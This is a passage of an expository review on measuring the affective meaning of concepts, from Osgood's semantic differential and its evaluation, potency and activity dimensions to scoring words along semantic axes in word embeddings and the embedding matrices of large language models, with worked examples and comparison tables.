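# Measuring the affective meaning of concepts in language models

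## The semantic differential and the three dimensions of affective meaning

The semantic differential measures a word's connotations. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed it at the University of Illinois in the 1950s. People rate a concept such as *mother* or *thunder* on a series of scales whose ends are opposite adjectives (good–bad, strong–weak, fast–slow), and the average ratings place the concept in a space of affective meaning. Osgood and his colleagues found that three dimensions explain most of the variation in the ratings: how good, how powerful and how lively the thing seems.

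Researchers have since applied the idea to computer models of language. These models represent words as long lists of numbers, and researchers can use those numbers, or the text a model produces, to compute where a person, a social group or AI itself falls on the same three dimensions. Language models describe people, rank them and sometimes choose between them, so a good measure of what a model associates with a group might help predict bias in how it will treat the group's members.

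### From a table of ratings to a few dimensions

A semantic differential study begins with a list of concepts and a list of scales. *Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the founding studies, in which 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 scales, including large–small, brave–cowardly and bass–treble. A scale usually has seven positions. *Cultural variations in sentiments* (Heise, 2014) codes the middle position as 0 and the positions on either side, labelled "slightly", "quite" and "extremely", as 1, 2 and 3, with positive values toward the nice, powerful or fast end and negative values toward the other. Averaging the ratings across raters gives a table with one row per concept and one column per scale.

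Many of the scales make no literal sense for many of the concepts. Tzeng, in *A Quantitative Method for Separation of Semantic Subspaces*, explains why researchers consider this an advantage. A tornado is neither fair nor unfair, so a rater who has to place it between "fair" and "unfair" can only answer by metaphor, relying on the adjectives' emotional associations instead of their dictionary meanings.

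An invented table with four concepts and four scales is enough to show the next step.

| Concept | good–bad | nice–awful | strong–weak | big–small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hero | +3 | +2 | +3 | +2 |
| baby | +2 | +3 | −3 | −2 |
| tyrant | −3 | −2 | +2 | +3 |
| coward | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

The first two columns rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.92, and so do the last two. Between the pairs there is almost no correlation (0.04 in size). Four columns therefore hold about two columns' worth of information. Principal component analysis makes this exact. It finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most across the concepts, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If $X$ is the table, the calculation uses the matrix

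$$X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}26&24&1&-1\\24&26&-1&1\\1&-1&26&24\\-1&1&24&26\end{pmatrix}$$

whose eigenvalues, 50, 50, 4 and 0, give the amount of variation along each component. The first two make up 100 of the total of 104, or 96%. One combines good–bad with nice–awful, and the other combines strong–weak with big–small. If each pair of scales is averaged, the hero sits at (2.5, 2.5), the baby at (2.5, −2.5), the tyrant at (−2.5, 2.5) and the coward at (−2.5, −2.5), and these two numbers recover all sixteen ratings to within half a point. Factor analysis, the tool Osgood favoured, is a close relative that models only the variation the scales share and sets aside whatever is peculiar to each. With either tool, the researcher has to look at which scales weigh most on a component and think of a name for it.

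Because the two large eigenvalues are equal, the analysis determines the plane in which the four concepts lie but not the axes within it. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs from coward to hero and the other from baby to tyrant, fits the table exactly as well. Real data rarely produce exactly equal eigenvalues, but researchers often rotate their factors to make them easier to interpret, and much of the later argument about Osgood's dimensions concerns where to draw the axes.

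### Evaluation, potency and activity

With real ratings and many more scales, three factors recur. Evaluation is goodness against badness, potency is powerfulness against powerlessness, and activity is liveliness against quietness. For American English, the standard short form that James (2015), in *The Affect of Symbols*, prints has four scales for each. Their positive ends are helpful, nice, good and sweet for evaluation; big, strong, powerful and deep for potency; young, fast, alive and noisy for activity. A concept's evaluation score is the mean over these scales and over all $N$ raters,

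$$E(c)=\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{4} r_{i,s}(c),$$

where $r_{i,s}(c)$ is rater $i$'s mark for concept $c$ on scale $s$. Potency and activity work the same way, and the three scores together form the concept's affective profile. Profiles have ordinary geometric distances. In Heise's example, a concept that is slightly nice, quite potent and slightly inactive (1, 2, −1) lies 3.9 units from one at (−2, 0.5, 1). Sociologists have since compiled dictionaries of such profiles and built a theory of social behaviour, affect control theory, on them.

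James writes that the three factors account for 60 to 65% of the variability in ratings, and calls this both the strength and the weakness of the technique. The semantic differential fails as a general measure of meaning because three numbers cannot distinguish the many thousands of words a speaker knows. Having only a few general dimensions is an advantage for measuring affect, because they apply to nearly anything, including colours, sounds and works of art.

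Still, three dimensions can distinguish concepts that would look alike on a single positive–negative scale. The hero and the baby in the table above, for example, have the same evaluation. Among the English words that Dodds and colleagues plot, *penniless* and *dictator* are both negative, but *penniless* is at the powerless end of the dominance scale and *dictator* is near the top. People pity someone who is penniless but fear a dictator. Two social groups may likewise be equally well liked, with one seen as capable and the other as in need of looking after. An employer who acted on those associations would treat their members quite differently.

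How much the three dimensions leave out depends on what people rate. Tzeng reanalysed data in which 50 men had judged 25 concepts, most of them kinds of person, on 59 scales, and kept seven factors. Three matched evaluation, potency and activity, and Tzeng named the others morality, predictability, humility and sociability. When most of the concepts are kinds of person, raters draw distinctions that would be lost in a more varied list that included both *mother* and *thunder*. Mayerberg and Bean found in two independent data sets that some factors held across concepts, while others arose only among the scales for one particular concept. An adjective pair that measures evaluation in general may therefore measure something else for the concept a researcher is studying.

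### Evidence from other cultures

Osgood's early raters were American, so the three factors could have been peculiar to English. He later directed a cross-cultural project, described by Heise, that tested this in 21 communities. Researchers in each place collected the adjectives that local people associated with 100 familiar concepts and had local people supply the opposites. This gave 50 scales per community, in the local language and not translated from English. Two hundred teenage boys then rated the 100 concepts. The analysts treated every scale in every community as a separate variable, 1,050 in all, and correlated them across the concepts. Scales from all the communities loaded on the same three factors. If each culture had judged things by its own standards, its scales would have tended to form separate factors.

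The precaution about translation seems sensible, judging by the short forms James gives for five languages. The evaluation scales include nectarlike–poisonous in Delhi Hindi and light–gloomy in Finnish. In Japanese, hard–soft measures activity, although it measured potency in the American studies.

Cultures can share these dimensions and still disagree about where a concept falls on them. To measure how much they agree, the project compiled an atlas of 620 concepts, each rated by 40 boys, and extended it to 30 cultures. Most of the data were later lost, but Heise had bought a printout covering 17 of the cultures at the university bookstore in 1978, and he scanned it decades later. For each concept, he took the median distance between profiles over all 136 pairs of cultures. The medians cluster around 1.1 or 1.2, slightly more than the step from "slightly good" to "quite good". When he shuffled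 the ratings among the concepts within each culture, the distances grew, so the cultures do share most of their sentiments. But German and Malaysian boys differed by 5.0 on *wine*, and White and Black Americans were further apart overall than many pairs of nations.

The evidence for the three dimensions comes from many languages, but the respondents were all adolescent boys surveyed around the 1960s. Any affective profile describes a particular population at a particular time, and so do the human norms against which researchers check a language model.

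### Valence, arousal and dominance

In 1974 the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and James Russell adapted the three dimensions to describe how an environment makes a person feel. They used pleasure, arousal and dominance as the emotional counterparts of evaluation, activity and potency. Most later writers call pleasure "valence", hence the abbreviation VAD. EPA lists the last two dimensions in the opposite order, which can cause mistakes when comparing tables.

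The shift from rating the object to rating one's own state matters most for the last dimension. Potency is the strength the rater ascribes to the object, while dominance, as Mehrabian and Russell meant it, is how much in control the rater feels. A tiger scores high on potency but low on dominance, because a person facing one feels little control. The gap is narrower for valence, since people tend to be pleased by what they think is good.

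Bradley and Lang's experiment in *Measuring emotion* (1994) supports this. People looked at a series of pictures and rated their reactions on both Mehrabian and Russell's 18 adjective scales and the Self-Assessment Manikin, a pictorial instrument that needs only three judgments. The two sets of ratings agreed closely on pleasure and arousal but differed on dominance, where Bradley and Lang suggest that the pictorial version may better track the viewer's personal response.

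Large word lists have blurred the distinction between how powerful a thing is and how in control the rater feels. The largest list that Dodds and colleagues consider is the NRC VAD lexicon, published by Saif Mohammad in 2018, which scores about 20,000 English words and phrases. Its raters were told that high dominance meant "dominant", "powerful" and "important", but also "in control of the situation". They seem to have judged the thing more often than their own state, because *murderous* and *dictator* score high, and few readers can feel in control when thinking of a dictator. Another widely used list, of nearly 14,000 words, asked people how controlled or in control they felt while reading. Its dominance scores correlate with valence at 0.72, compared with 0.49 in Mohammad's lexicon. The wording may be part of the reason, since pleasant things rarely make people feel overpowered, but the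 two lists also used different rating formats. A model's "dominance" score can therefore match one set of human norms but not another because the raters answered different questions.

### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists who study stereotypes generally use two different dimensions, warmth and competence. In the stereotype content model, warmth concerns a group's intentions, and competence concerns its ability to carry them out. Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2013), in *Integrating the stereotype content model (warmth and competence) and the Osgood semantic differential*, asked how these dimensions relate to evaluation and potency. They had 73 US adults rate how most Americans view 23 social groups, such as rich people, the elderly and Muslims. Each participant rated about half of the groups.

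Evaluation correlated with both warmth (0.80) and competence (0.48). Potency correlated positively with competence (0.49) and negatively with warmth (−0.38, just short of conventional significance with only 23 groups). So evaluation runs from groups that seem cold and incompetent to groups that seem warm and competent. Potency runs from groups that seem warm but incompetent, whom people tend to patronise, to groups that seem cold but competent, whom they tend to envy. Warmth and competence therefore lie roughly along the diagonals of evaluation and potency, and vice versa. In the invented table, competence would be the line from coward to hero, and warmth the line from tyrant to baby.

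Warmth and competence correspond only loosely to evaluation and potency. Evaluation is closer to warmth than to competence, and warmth and competence together explain 79% of the variation in evaluation but only 43% of the variation in potency. A researcher with scores in one system can roughly estimate scores in the other, with a good deal of error for potency.

Kervyn and colleagues found no significant correlation between activity and any of the other four dimensions. The strongest correlation, with potency, was 0.39. Osgood's group had already noticed that for social objects, potency and activity tend to merge into a single factor, which they named dynamism. Activity scores for social groups therefore deserve less confidence than evaluation or potency scores.

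### The power–danger–structure proposal

Dodds and colleagues argue that researchers have been using the wrong axes for affective meaning. Their main data are Mohammad's scores for 20,006 words and phrases. Raters saw four terms at a time and picked the highest and lowest on one dimension. This format gives more consistent results than seven-point scales. Dodds and colleagues shift the scores to run from −0.5 to +0.5.

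If valence, arousal and dominance were independent, their correlations would be close to zero. They are −0.27 for valence and arousal, 0.30 for arousal and dominance, and 0.49 for valence and dominance. Singular value decomposition, which here does the same job as principal component analysis, shows that the cloud of words is rather flat. Its three components carry 55.6%, 35.3% and 9.1% of the variation. From the words at the extremes, Dodds and colleagues name them goodness, aggression and structure, the last running from *protocol* and *corporation* to *confetti* and *popcorn*. They then turn the first two by 45 degrees. One of the resulting axes, power, goes from *void* and *empty* to *success*, and the other, danger, from *serenity* to *murderer*. In terms of the original scores for valence ($V$), arousal ($A$) and dominance ($D$),

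$$\begin{aligned}\text{power}&\approx 0.72\,D+0.50\,V+0.48\,A\\ \text{danger}&\approx 0.69\,A-0.72\,V+0.04\,D\\ \text{structure}&\approx 0.55\,A+0.48\,V-0.69\,D\end{aligned}$$

with positive structure scores meaning, somewhat confusingly, *less* structure. The word *dominance* itself has a valence of 0.04, an arousal of 0.28 and a dominance of 0.34. The formulas turn these into a power of 0.40, a danger of 0.18 and a structure of −0.06. Its distance from neutral is 0.44 in either system.

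That distance and the distances between words stay the same because the new axes are a rotation of the old ones, with one axis reversed. The new scores add no information to the old ones. Dodds and colleagues make claims about the shape of the cloud of words and about which axes suit it. The claim about shape is well supported for this lexicon, because raters' dominance scores were mostly a blend of goodness and aggression, and the independent third direction was minor.

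The preference for power and danger over goodness and aggression is harder to defend from the ratings alone. The decomposition yields goodness and aggression, and the extra rotation makes the axes correlated again, at −0.22. Dodds and colleagues reject VAD for a stronger correlation of this kind. They make the rotation because of how people use words. They weighted the words by frequency in seven bodies of text, including a century of English fiction, Wikipedia, talk radio and Twitter. In all seven, usage leaned toward the safe end of the danger axis, with no comparable lean on the power axis. On this reading, the well-known tendency of language toward positive words is a by-product of a tendency toward safe ones.

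Mohammad's raters answered only three questions, so the study's analysis could return at most three dimensions and cannot show what fifty adjective scales would have produced. The evidence counts against VAD as a questionnaire more than against Osgood's original factor analysis, although Dodds and colleagues treat the two as equivalent and call Osgood's activity dimension an error. They do recommend that future studies start again from 20 to 50 simple adjective pairs. Their best support may come from a separate project of that kind, which rated 2,000 fictional characters on 464 traits. Its first dimension runs from fool to hero, with incompetent–competent among the top traits, and its second from angel to demon, with kind–cruel and warm–quarrelsome. These dimensions look much like power and danger, but also much like competence and reversed warmth, which suggests that when the targets are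 characters or people, the diagonals are at least as natural a choice as Osgood's axes.

Linguists have been less enthusiastic. In *Essence of meaning*, a guest post on the blog Language Log, Shackleton welcomed the proposal but wondered whether the third axis might be animacy. Readers objected that the data are all English, and one, Kenny Easwaran, asked what is at stake in calling a handful of dimensions the "essence" of meaning when language models need hundreds to use words sensibly. For measuring affect, the choice of axes matters less than having all three scores. Anyone with VAD scores on Mohammad's scale can convert them with the formulas above, but valence alone is not enough, because danger depends on arousal almost as much as on valence.

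### Vectors, layers and implicit attitudes

According to an editor's note under Shackleton's post, early attempts to compute distances between words from the documents in which they occur took some inspiration from the semantic differential. These attempts led to word vectors, also known as word embeddings. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a program derives from the contexts in which a word appears, so that words with similar contexts get similar lists. The individual numbers need not mean anything, but subtracting the vector for *bad* from the vector for *good* gives a direction called a semantic axis. How far another word's vector points along this axis (its projection) can stand in for a human rating on the good–bad scale.

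A large language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands. A common word is often one token, but an unusual surname may take several, which makes it harder to give the name a single score.

The embedding matrix is the table where the model looks up a starting vector for each token. A token has the same row in every text, so *bank* starts with the same vector whether the text is about a river or a mortgage. Researchers have found three components much like Osgood's in embedding matrices.

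From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer revises the vector at every position in the text, using the vectors at other positions. The revised vectors are called hidden activations, and they differ between the two uses of *bank*. A score from the embedding matrix therefore applies to a word in general, while a score from hidden activations applies to the word in one sentence, at one layer.

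Many studies of language models use the term "implicit attitudes", which comes from social psychology. There it refers to evaluations that psychologists infer from people's behaviour without asking their opinion. A typical test measures how much faster someone sorts words when a group's name shares a response key with pleasant words than when it shares one with unpleasant words. Psychologists still disagree about what this difference in speed reveals. Language models have no comparable response time to measure, and for them the term covers any evaluative association that researchers find without asking the model what it thinks, for instance in its vectors. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or beliefs. As with people, direct questions can miss these associations. Developers train models to give even-handed answers to direct questions about social groups, and a model can learn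 to do so while its vectors still place one group's names closer to *weak* or *bad* than another's.

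## Reading affective scores from word embeddings

A word embedding gives every word in its vocabulary one fixed vector, so it is the simplest place to compute an affective profile. Two widely used embeddings are word2vec, which Google released in 2013, and GloVe, from Stanford University. Both learn their vectors from very large collections of text, without human ratings, so any match between the vectors and people's ratings comes from how writers use words.

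### From word pairs to a score

To measure evaluation, a researcher first lists pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and nice–awful. For each pair $k$, the researcher subtracts the vector of the negative word $n_k$ from the vector of the positive word $p_k$. The subtraction removes what the two words share (both are adjectives, and both turn up in reviews) and keeps what separates them. Dividing each difference by its length stops a pair whose words happen to lie far apart from dominating. The average of the results is the semantic axis:

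$$\mathbf a=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathbf v(p_k)-\mathbf v(n_k)}{\lVert \mathbf v(p_k)-\mathbf v(n_k)\rVert}$$

The score of a word $w$ is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the axis:

$$s(w)=\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf v(w)}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v(w)\rVert}$$

It runs from 1 (the same direction as the axis) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (the opposite direction).

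Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of the usual 300 or so, *good* minus *bad* is (2, 0), and *nice* minus *awful* is (0.28, 0.96). Dividing these differences by their lengths, 2 and 1, gives (1, 0) and (0.28, 0.96), which average to (0.64, 0.48). Rescaling the average to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6). A word at (0.6, 0.8) then scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, close to the maximum, and a word at (−1, 0) scores −0.8. Repeating the procedure with pairs like strong–weak and fast–slow gives the remaining scores in the profile.

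*The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) used differences of this kind, such as *rich* minus *poor*, to study how ideas of social class changed over time. Some researchers average the differences without normalising them, and some use the dot product with the axis instead of the cosine. Unlike the cosine, the dot product depends on the length of the word's vector, so a word at (1.2, 1.6) has the same cosine as the one at (0.6, 0.8) but twice the dot product. Since length partly reflects how often a word occurs, the cosine is usually the safer choice.

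With either version, a word that scores zero is not necessarily neutral. Most words may fall on the same side of zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how other words score. Studies therefore mostly check the scores by correlating them with human ratings, since a correlation does not depend on where zero lies or how large the units are.

### How closely the scores match people's ratings

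*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test of the method. It compares axis scores from GloVe with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or cities by cost. The 17 features included valence and arousal. Three words marked each end of a feature (for danger, *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening* against *safe*, *harmless* and *calm*), and the axis was the average of the nine vector differences between words at opposite ends. For each combination, 25 people rated the items on a slider with the same words at its ends.

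The median correlation was 0.47. Given two items from a category, the axis typically put them in the same order as people did 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The results varied widely, from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. Disagreement among the raters does not explain the failures, since the ratings from two halves of a typical group correlated at 0.94. The successes were not due to a few extreme items either. In the 32 combinations with a significant match, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, but agreement among the raters also fell.

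Grand and colleagues also tried projecting onto the words for only one end of the scale. The median correlation dropped to 0.06, so most of the correlation depends on subtracting one end from the other. The choice of embedding also mattered, and the median was 0.33 with word2vec instead of GloVe.

Labels for people are a harder case. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked 247 respondents about 57 such labels, including *judge*, *toddler* and *thug*, on seventeen dimensions, among them evaluation, potency and activity. They added three earlier sets of ratings, then computed axis scores with twelve embeddings, several lists of word pairs and five ways of placing a word on the axis. The average correlation with the surveys was 0.32. The correlation depended more on the dimension being measured than on the method,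 and elaborate scoring rules improved it little. Some dimensions correlated much better than others, with evaluation and potency ahead of activity.

They also checked whether the embedding ranked individual labels correctly. For example, they compared *boy* with every label that respondents had clearly placed above or below it in age. With the best method for each dimension, about 75% of these comparisons were correct. Accuracy was almost perfect for labels at the extremes of a dimension but much less predictable near the middle, so an axis can't reliably show which of two moderately liked groups people like more. The embeddings captured respondents' racial associations with *thug* and *criminal* perfectly, for instance, but not those with *liberal*.

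### Learning the direction from ratings

Supervised methods replace the hand-picked pairs with examples. The researcher takes words that people have already rated and fits a regression,

$$\hat E(w)=b+\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf v(w),$$

choosing $\mathbf u$ and $b$ so that the predictions come as close as possible to the ratings. The vector $\mathbf u$ does the job of the semantic axis. A neural network can take the place of the regression if the relationship is not a straight line.

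This usually predicts better, but someone has to collect the ratings, and the direction reflects the people who gave them. It can also pick up anything that correlates with high ratings, whereas an axis built from *good* and *bad* has a meaning fixed in advance. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) combines word pairs with human ratings to try to reduce the noise in both. Ratings can also be useful beyond the scale on which people gave them. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) combined them with language-derived vectors to predict people's implicit attitudes, and their predictions were more accurate than those from existing methods or from the attitudes people stated openly.

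*Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments* (Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson, 2022) describes four EPA studies from *Word Embeddings Reveal How Fundamental Sentiments Structure Natural Language* (van Loon and Freese, 2022). Van Loon and Freese began with word2vec vectors and a dictionary of EPA ratings from online workers. In their second study, they trained a neural network to predict the ratings from word2vec and GloVe vectors. This improved the predictions substantially, most of all for potency and activity. The network did about as well on newly collected ratings. The fourth study used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which computes a word's vector from the sentence around it. The results were similar to those with the older embeddings.

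Mostafavi and colleagues suspected that van Loon and Freese had given BERT too little context by using fragments such as "assailant is", so they generated whole sentences in which one person acts on another, such as "Happy employee greets bossy employer". Each sentence contains two identities (kinds of person), two modifiers and one behaviour. They trained BERT, with a small network on top, to output the three EPA scores for each of these five words. To score a new word, they put it into hundreds of sentences and averaged the estimates.

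They compared methods on 139 identities, 122 behaviours and 99 modifiers held out of their own training. The table gives the correlations with human ratings for evaluation, potency and activity, in that order. Its last row shows how well three older surveys of American students agree with the survey that supplied the ratings.

| Method | Identities | Behaviours | Modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis scores plus regression | 0.65, 0.53, 0.18 | 0.73, 0.45, 0.51 | 0.87, 0.86, 0.57 |
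| Regression on word vectors | 0.82, 0.64, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.52, 0.52 | 0.90, 0.89, 0.74 |
| Van Loon and Freese's BERT network | 0.86, 0.71, 0.53 | 0.90, 0.75, 0.77 | 0.92, 0.89, 0.77 |
| Mostafavi and colleagues' BERT network | 0.89, 0.81, 0.68 | 0.87, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.94, 0.91, 0.87 |
| Older surveys | 0.93–0.96, 0.90–0.91, 0.54–0.81 | 0.95–0.97, 0.80–0.81, 0.32–0.70 | 0.96–0.97, 0.91–0.92, 0.79–0.86 |

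Mostafavi and colleagues conclude that their network does about as well as a new survey would. That is fair for average error, but the network's correlations for identities are still lower than those between surveys, on both evaluation and potency. The comparison also favors the network, because the older surveys date from 1978 to 2003 and the ratings from 2012 to 2014. A new survey would probably agree with the ratings more closely than the older ones did.

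### Dimensions that emerge without chosen scales

Using word pairs or ratings requires choosing the dimensions in advance. The alternative is to find the dimensions by applying principal component analysis to the vectors themselves, as Osgood's group applied factor analysis to ratings.

In word2vec vectors of 12,344 English words, the affective dimensions appear only in later components. The first component correlates best with word frequency (0.42) and the second with concreteness (0.64). Valence appears on the fifth (0.50) and dominance on the seventh (0.38), while no component stands out for arousal. The space also has far more than three dimensions. It takes 254 of the 300 components to cover 95% of the variation, compared with 280 when the numbers in each vector are shuffled.

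These results differ from Osgood's because the data differ. On many of his scales, raters could judge a word only by its connotations. In the text used to train embeddings, word choice depends on connotation but also on topic, grammar and style. But *Emotion topology* (2024) used embeddings trained on emotional material, social media posts and readers' annotations of the emotions in them, and reports emotional components much like those in earlier research.

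An affective axis is therefore one fairly minor direction among many in the embedding space. The words at the negative end of the fifth ("valence") component include *harmful* but also *rectal* and *sphincter*, so the component seems to mix unpleasantness with anatomy. A hand-built axis can have the same problem if its word pairs differ in something besides affect.

### What distorts an axis

Frequency is one such difference. If the positive words on a list are all common and the negative ones rare, the differences between them will point partly along the first component, and common words will score as slightly better than rare ones. Using the cosine does not prevent this, because it corrects for a vector's length but not its direction. Pairing words that occur about equally often does. Scores for rare target words are also less reliable, because their vectors are learned from only a few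 occurrences.

Opposites also tend to have similar vectors, because they fit the same sentences. Soup can be hot or cold, and reviews call films good or bad. Subtracting two nearly equal vectors leaves a small difference, which chance patterns in the training text can strongly affect. Results from Grand and colleagues suggest that the problem is serious. On average, each of the nine differences that made up an axis had a cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, an angle of nearly 58 degrees. Some of this agreement is built in, because all nine differences come from the same six words. If all six vectors were the same length and equally similar to one another, with synonyms no closer than opposites, the cosine would still be $4/\sqrt{88}$, or 0.43. The synonyms at each end therefore resembled one another only a little more than they resembled their opposites.

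Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, build axes from BERT vectors of adjectives in selected sentences. They keep sentences in which BERT, when the adjective is hidden, would predict a synonym but not an opposite. "There are ___ women who are willing" gives little evidence about the missing adjective, whereas a mention of a "monster-like costume" makes *ugly* much more likely than *beautiful*.

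The practical effect of the choice of pairs is less settled. Joseph and Morgan found that it usually made little difference, but for gender, replacing pairs such as *he*–*she* with the words from the survey's own scale cut the correlation by about 0.5. The scale's words were the obvious choice, and nothing in the list itself showed that they would do worse. Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, propose a check that needs no human ratings. They simulate a series of documents whose word probabilities shift step by step, and use them to compute a reliability coefficient for the list. The coefficient can rule out unreliable lists, but a reliable list can still measure the wrong thing.

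The embedding itself is another source of error. *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* reports that adding or removing particular documents can substantially change which words are neighbours, especially when the body of text is small, and recommends averaging over several embeddings. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) treats this as a standard measurement problem and examines consistency across the random seeds used in training, across scoring rules and across the words on the list, none of which a study tests if it reports only one axis in one embedding.

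Finally, a word embedding gives each word a single vector for all its senses. In the ratings that Mostafavi and colleagues used, the noun *judge* is good and very powerful (1.15 for evaluation, 2.53 for potency), but the verb is bad and only mildly powerful (−1.83 and 0.71). A single vector cannot match both sets of ratings. Their BERT network estimates the two senses separately, and its estimates are within 0.1 of all six human scores for the word. Its average errors on new words are much larger, from about 0.4 to 0.7, so *judge* may have been among its training words.

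### Why potency lags behind evaluation

Evaluation is nearly always the easiest of the three dimensions to recover. The best-known evidence that potency is the hardest comes from *Semi-Supervised Affective Meaning Lexicon Expansion Using Semantic and Distributed Word Representations* (Alhothali and Hoey, 2017). Alhothali and Hoey started from a small set of rated words and linked every word to those with similar vectors or, in some versions, to its dictionary synonyms. They then repeatedly set each unrated word's scores to a weighted average of its neighbours' scores, while keeping the rated words' scores fixed. They tested the results against about 8,300 words from a list of nearly 14,000 that people had rated for how happy, aroused and in control each word made them feel. In the best version, rank correlations (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) were 0.51 for evaluation, 0.29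 for potency and 0.46 for activity. The order was the same for a supervised model, with correlations of 0.63, 0.42 and 0.50.

The labels on the last two numbers are probably swapped. Alhothali and Hoey treat the list's dominance ratings as potency and its arousal ratings as activity. But in the examples they print, *successful* has a human potency of 0.09 and an activity of 2.9, and *injustice* has 1.6 and −1.86. These ratings oddly make success neither strong nor weak, yet intensely lively. They make sense if the columns are in the order valence, arousal, dominance, because success leaves people feeling in control, while injustice agitates them and leaves them powerless. The worst result would then belong to arousal, which would fit the other studies. Joseph and Morgan found activity the weakest of the three, and it is also the weakest for identities and modifiers under every method that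 Mostafavi and colleagues compared.

Methods still predict potency less well than evaluation in nearly every comparison, partly because people agree about potency less. The surveys in the table correlate at 0.95 or more on the evaluation of behaviours but at only about 0.8 on their potency, so a method that reaches 0.8 on potency has little room to improve. Lower agreement explains the gap for behaviours and modifiers but not for identities, where the surveys correlate at 0.9 and the best network reaches 0.81.

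The items may also differ less in potency. Across the seventeen dimensions Joseph and Morgan studied, embeddings recovered the average human ratings more accurately when those ratings were more spread out (a correlation of 0.91). If a researcher picks groups that all seem about equally strong, the correlation for potency will be weak however good the axis is. However, the 0.91 figure describes a pattern across all the dimensions and is not specific to potency.

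Mostafavi and colleagues suggest that potency is harder to recover than evaluation because fixed vectors mix a word's senses. Among words that name both an identity and a behaviour, the two evaluation ratings correlate at 0.73, but the potency ratings at 0.55 and the activity ratings at 0.40, so merging the senses should hurt potency more. Their network, which takes whole sentences as input, recovers potency much better than regression on fixed vectors. But it differs from that regression in other ways too, and van Loon and Freese's network had already raised the potency figure for behaviours from 0.52 to 0.75 with hardly any context. Some of that gain may be illusory, since they trained their network on another survey that may have included the test words. The explanation is plausible, but no one has isolated the effect of mixing senses.

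Text may contain too little information about strength, but that cannot fully explain the axis's result for potency. Regression also relies on fixed vectors learned from text, and it recovers more of potency than the axis does (0.64 against 0.53 for identities). Text does leave something out, since De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind*, found that adding visual and affective features to text-based models brought them closer to human judgments.

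This suggests that the axis itself is responsible. Good things tend to seem strong, and for identities, people's evaluation and potency ratings correlate at 0.55. An axis-based potency score that reaches 0.53 therefore predicts potency no better than people's evaluation ratings would. The BERT network does better, since its potency estimates still correlate with human potency ratings at 0.72 when human evaluation is held constant. A finding that an embedding places a group toward *weak* needs the same control for evaluation, because the score may only mean that the group's name lies toward *bad*.

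## The embedding matrices of large language models

The embedding matrix of a large language model is much like a word embedding, and researchers can score its vectors with the same axes they use for word2vec or GloVe. Unlike those embeddings, the matrix is part of a model that answers questions, so researchers can also alter a word's vector and see whether the answers change.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) did both in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They studied nine models, three each from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The Gemma models have 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the largest of the nine has 72 billion.

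### The survey and the axes

The human ratings come from an online survey by Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston, with 1,750 respondents who roughly matched the US population. The survey reused 360 words from a 1958 semantic differential study. Each person rated only some of the words on some of the scales, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

Kozlowski and colleagues kept the 301 words that are single tokens in the models' vocabularies and cut the scales from 40 to 28. They dropped some scales that nearly duplicated others (human–machine was too close to natural–artificial), and deserving–undeserving because it had too few usable opposites. They also dropped liberal–conservative because the ratings varied too much to give a reliable average, so the study doesn't show how well the method would handle politically contested associations.

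For each remaining scale, they built an axis from ten pairs of opposites, using the same formulas as for word embeddings. Scoring every word on every axis gives a table of 301 rows and 28 columns, laid out like the table of human ratings.

### Agreement with people's ratings

In the Gemma models, the correlations between the axis scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama and Qwen gave similar but moderately weaker results. These correlations are not much better than those for GloVe, for which Grand and colleagues found a median of 0.47, although they used different words and scales. A much larger model does not necessarily have a better embedding matrix, because its later layers can add information that the starting vectors lack.

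The second comparison looks at how the scales relate to one another. People who rate a thing as soft tend to rate it as kind too, and a correlation like this can be computed for each of the 378 pairs of scales. Kozlowski and colleagues computed the same correlations from the axis scores in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82. Scales that are strongly correlated in people's ratings therefore tend to be strongly correlated in the matrix, although the correlations in the matrix are weaker overall.

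This match doesn't seem to come from the choice of words, for instance from a list that happened to contain many things that are both soft and kind. When Kozlowski and colleagues used the model's whole vocabulary instead, the figure was still 0.73. They also compared the survey with the cosines between the axes themselves, which don't depend on the 301 words, and found a correlation of 0.76.

### Only part of the EPA structure

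In a principal component analysis of the axis scores, three components together explain 40 to 55% of the variance. If the 28 scales were uncorrelated, any three components would explain about 11%. Three components explain an even larger share of the variance in the human ratings.

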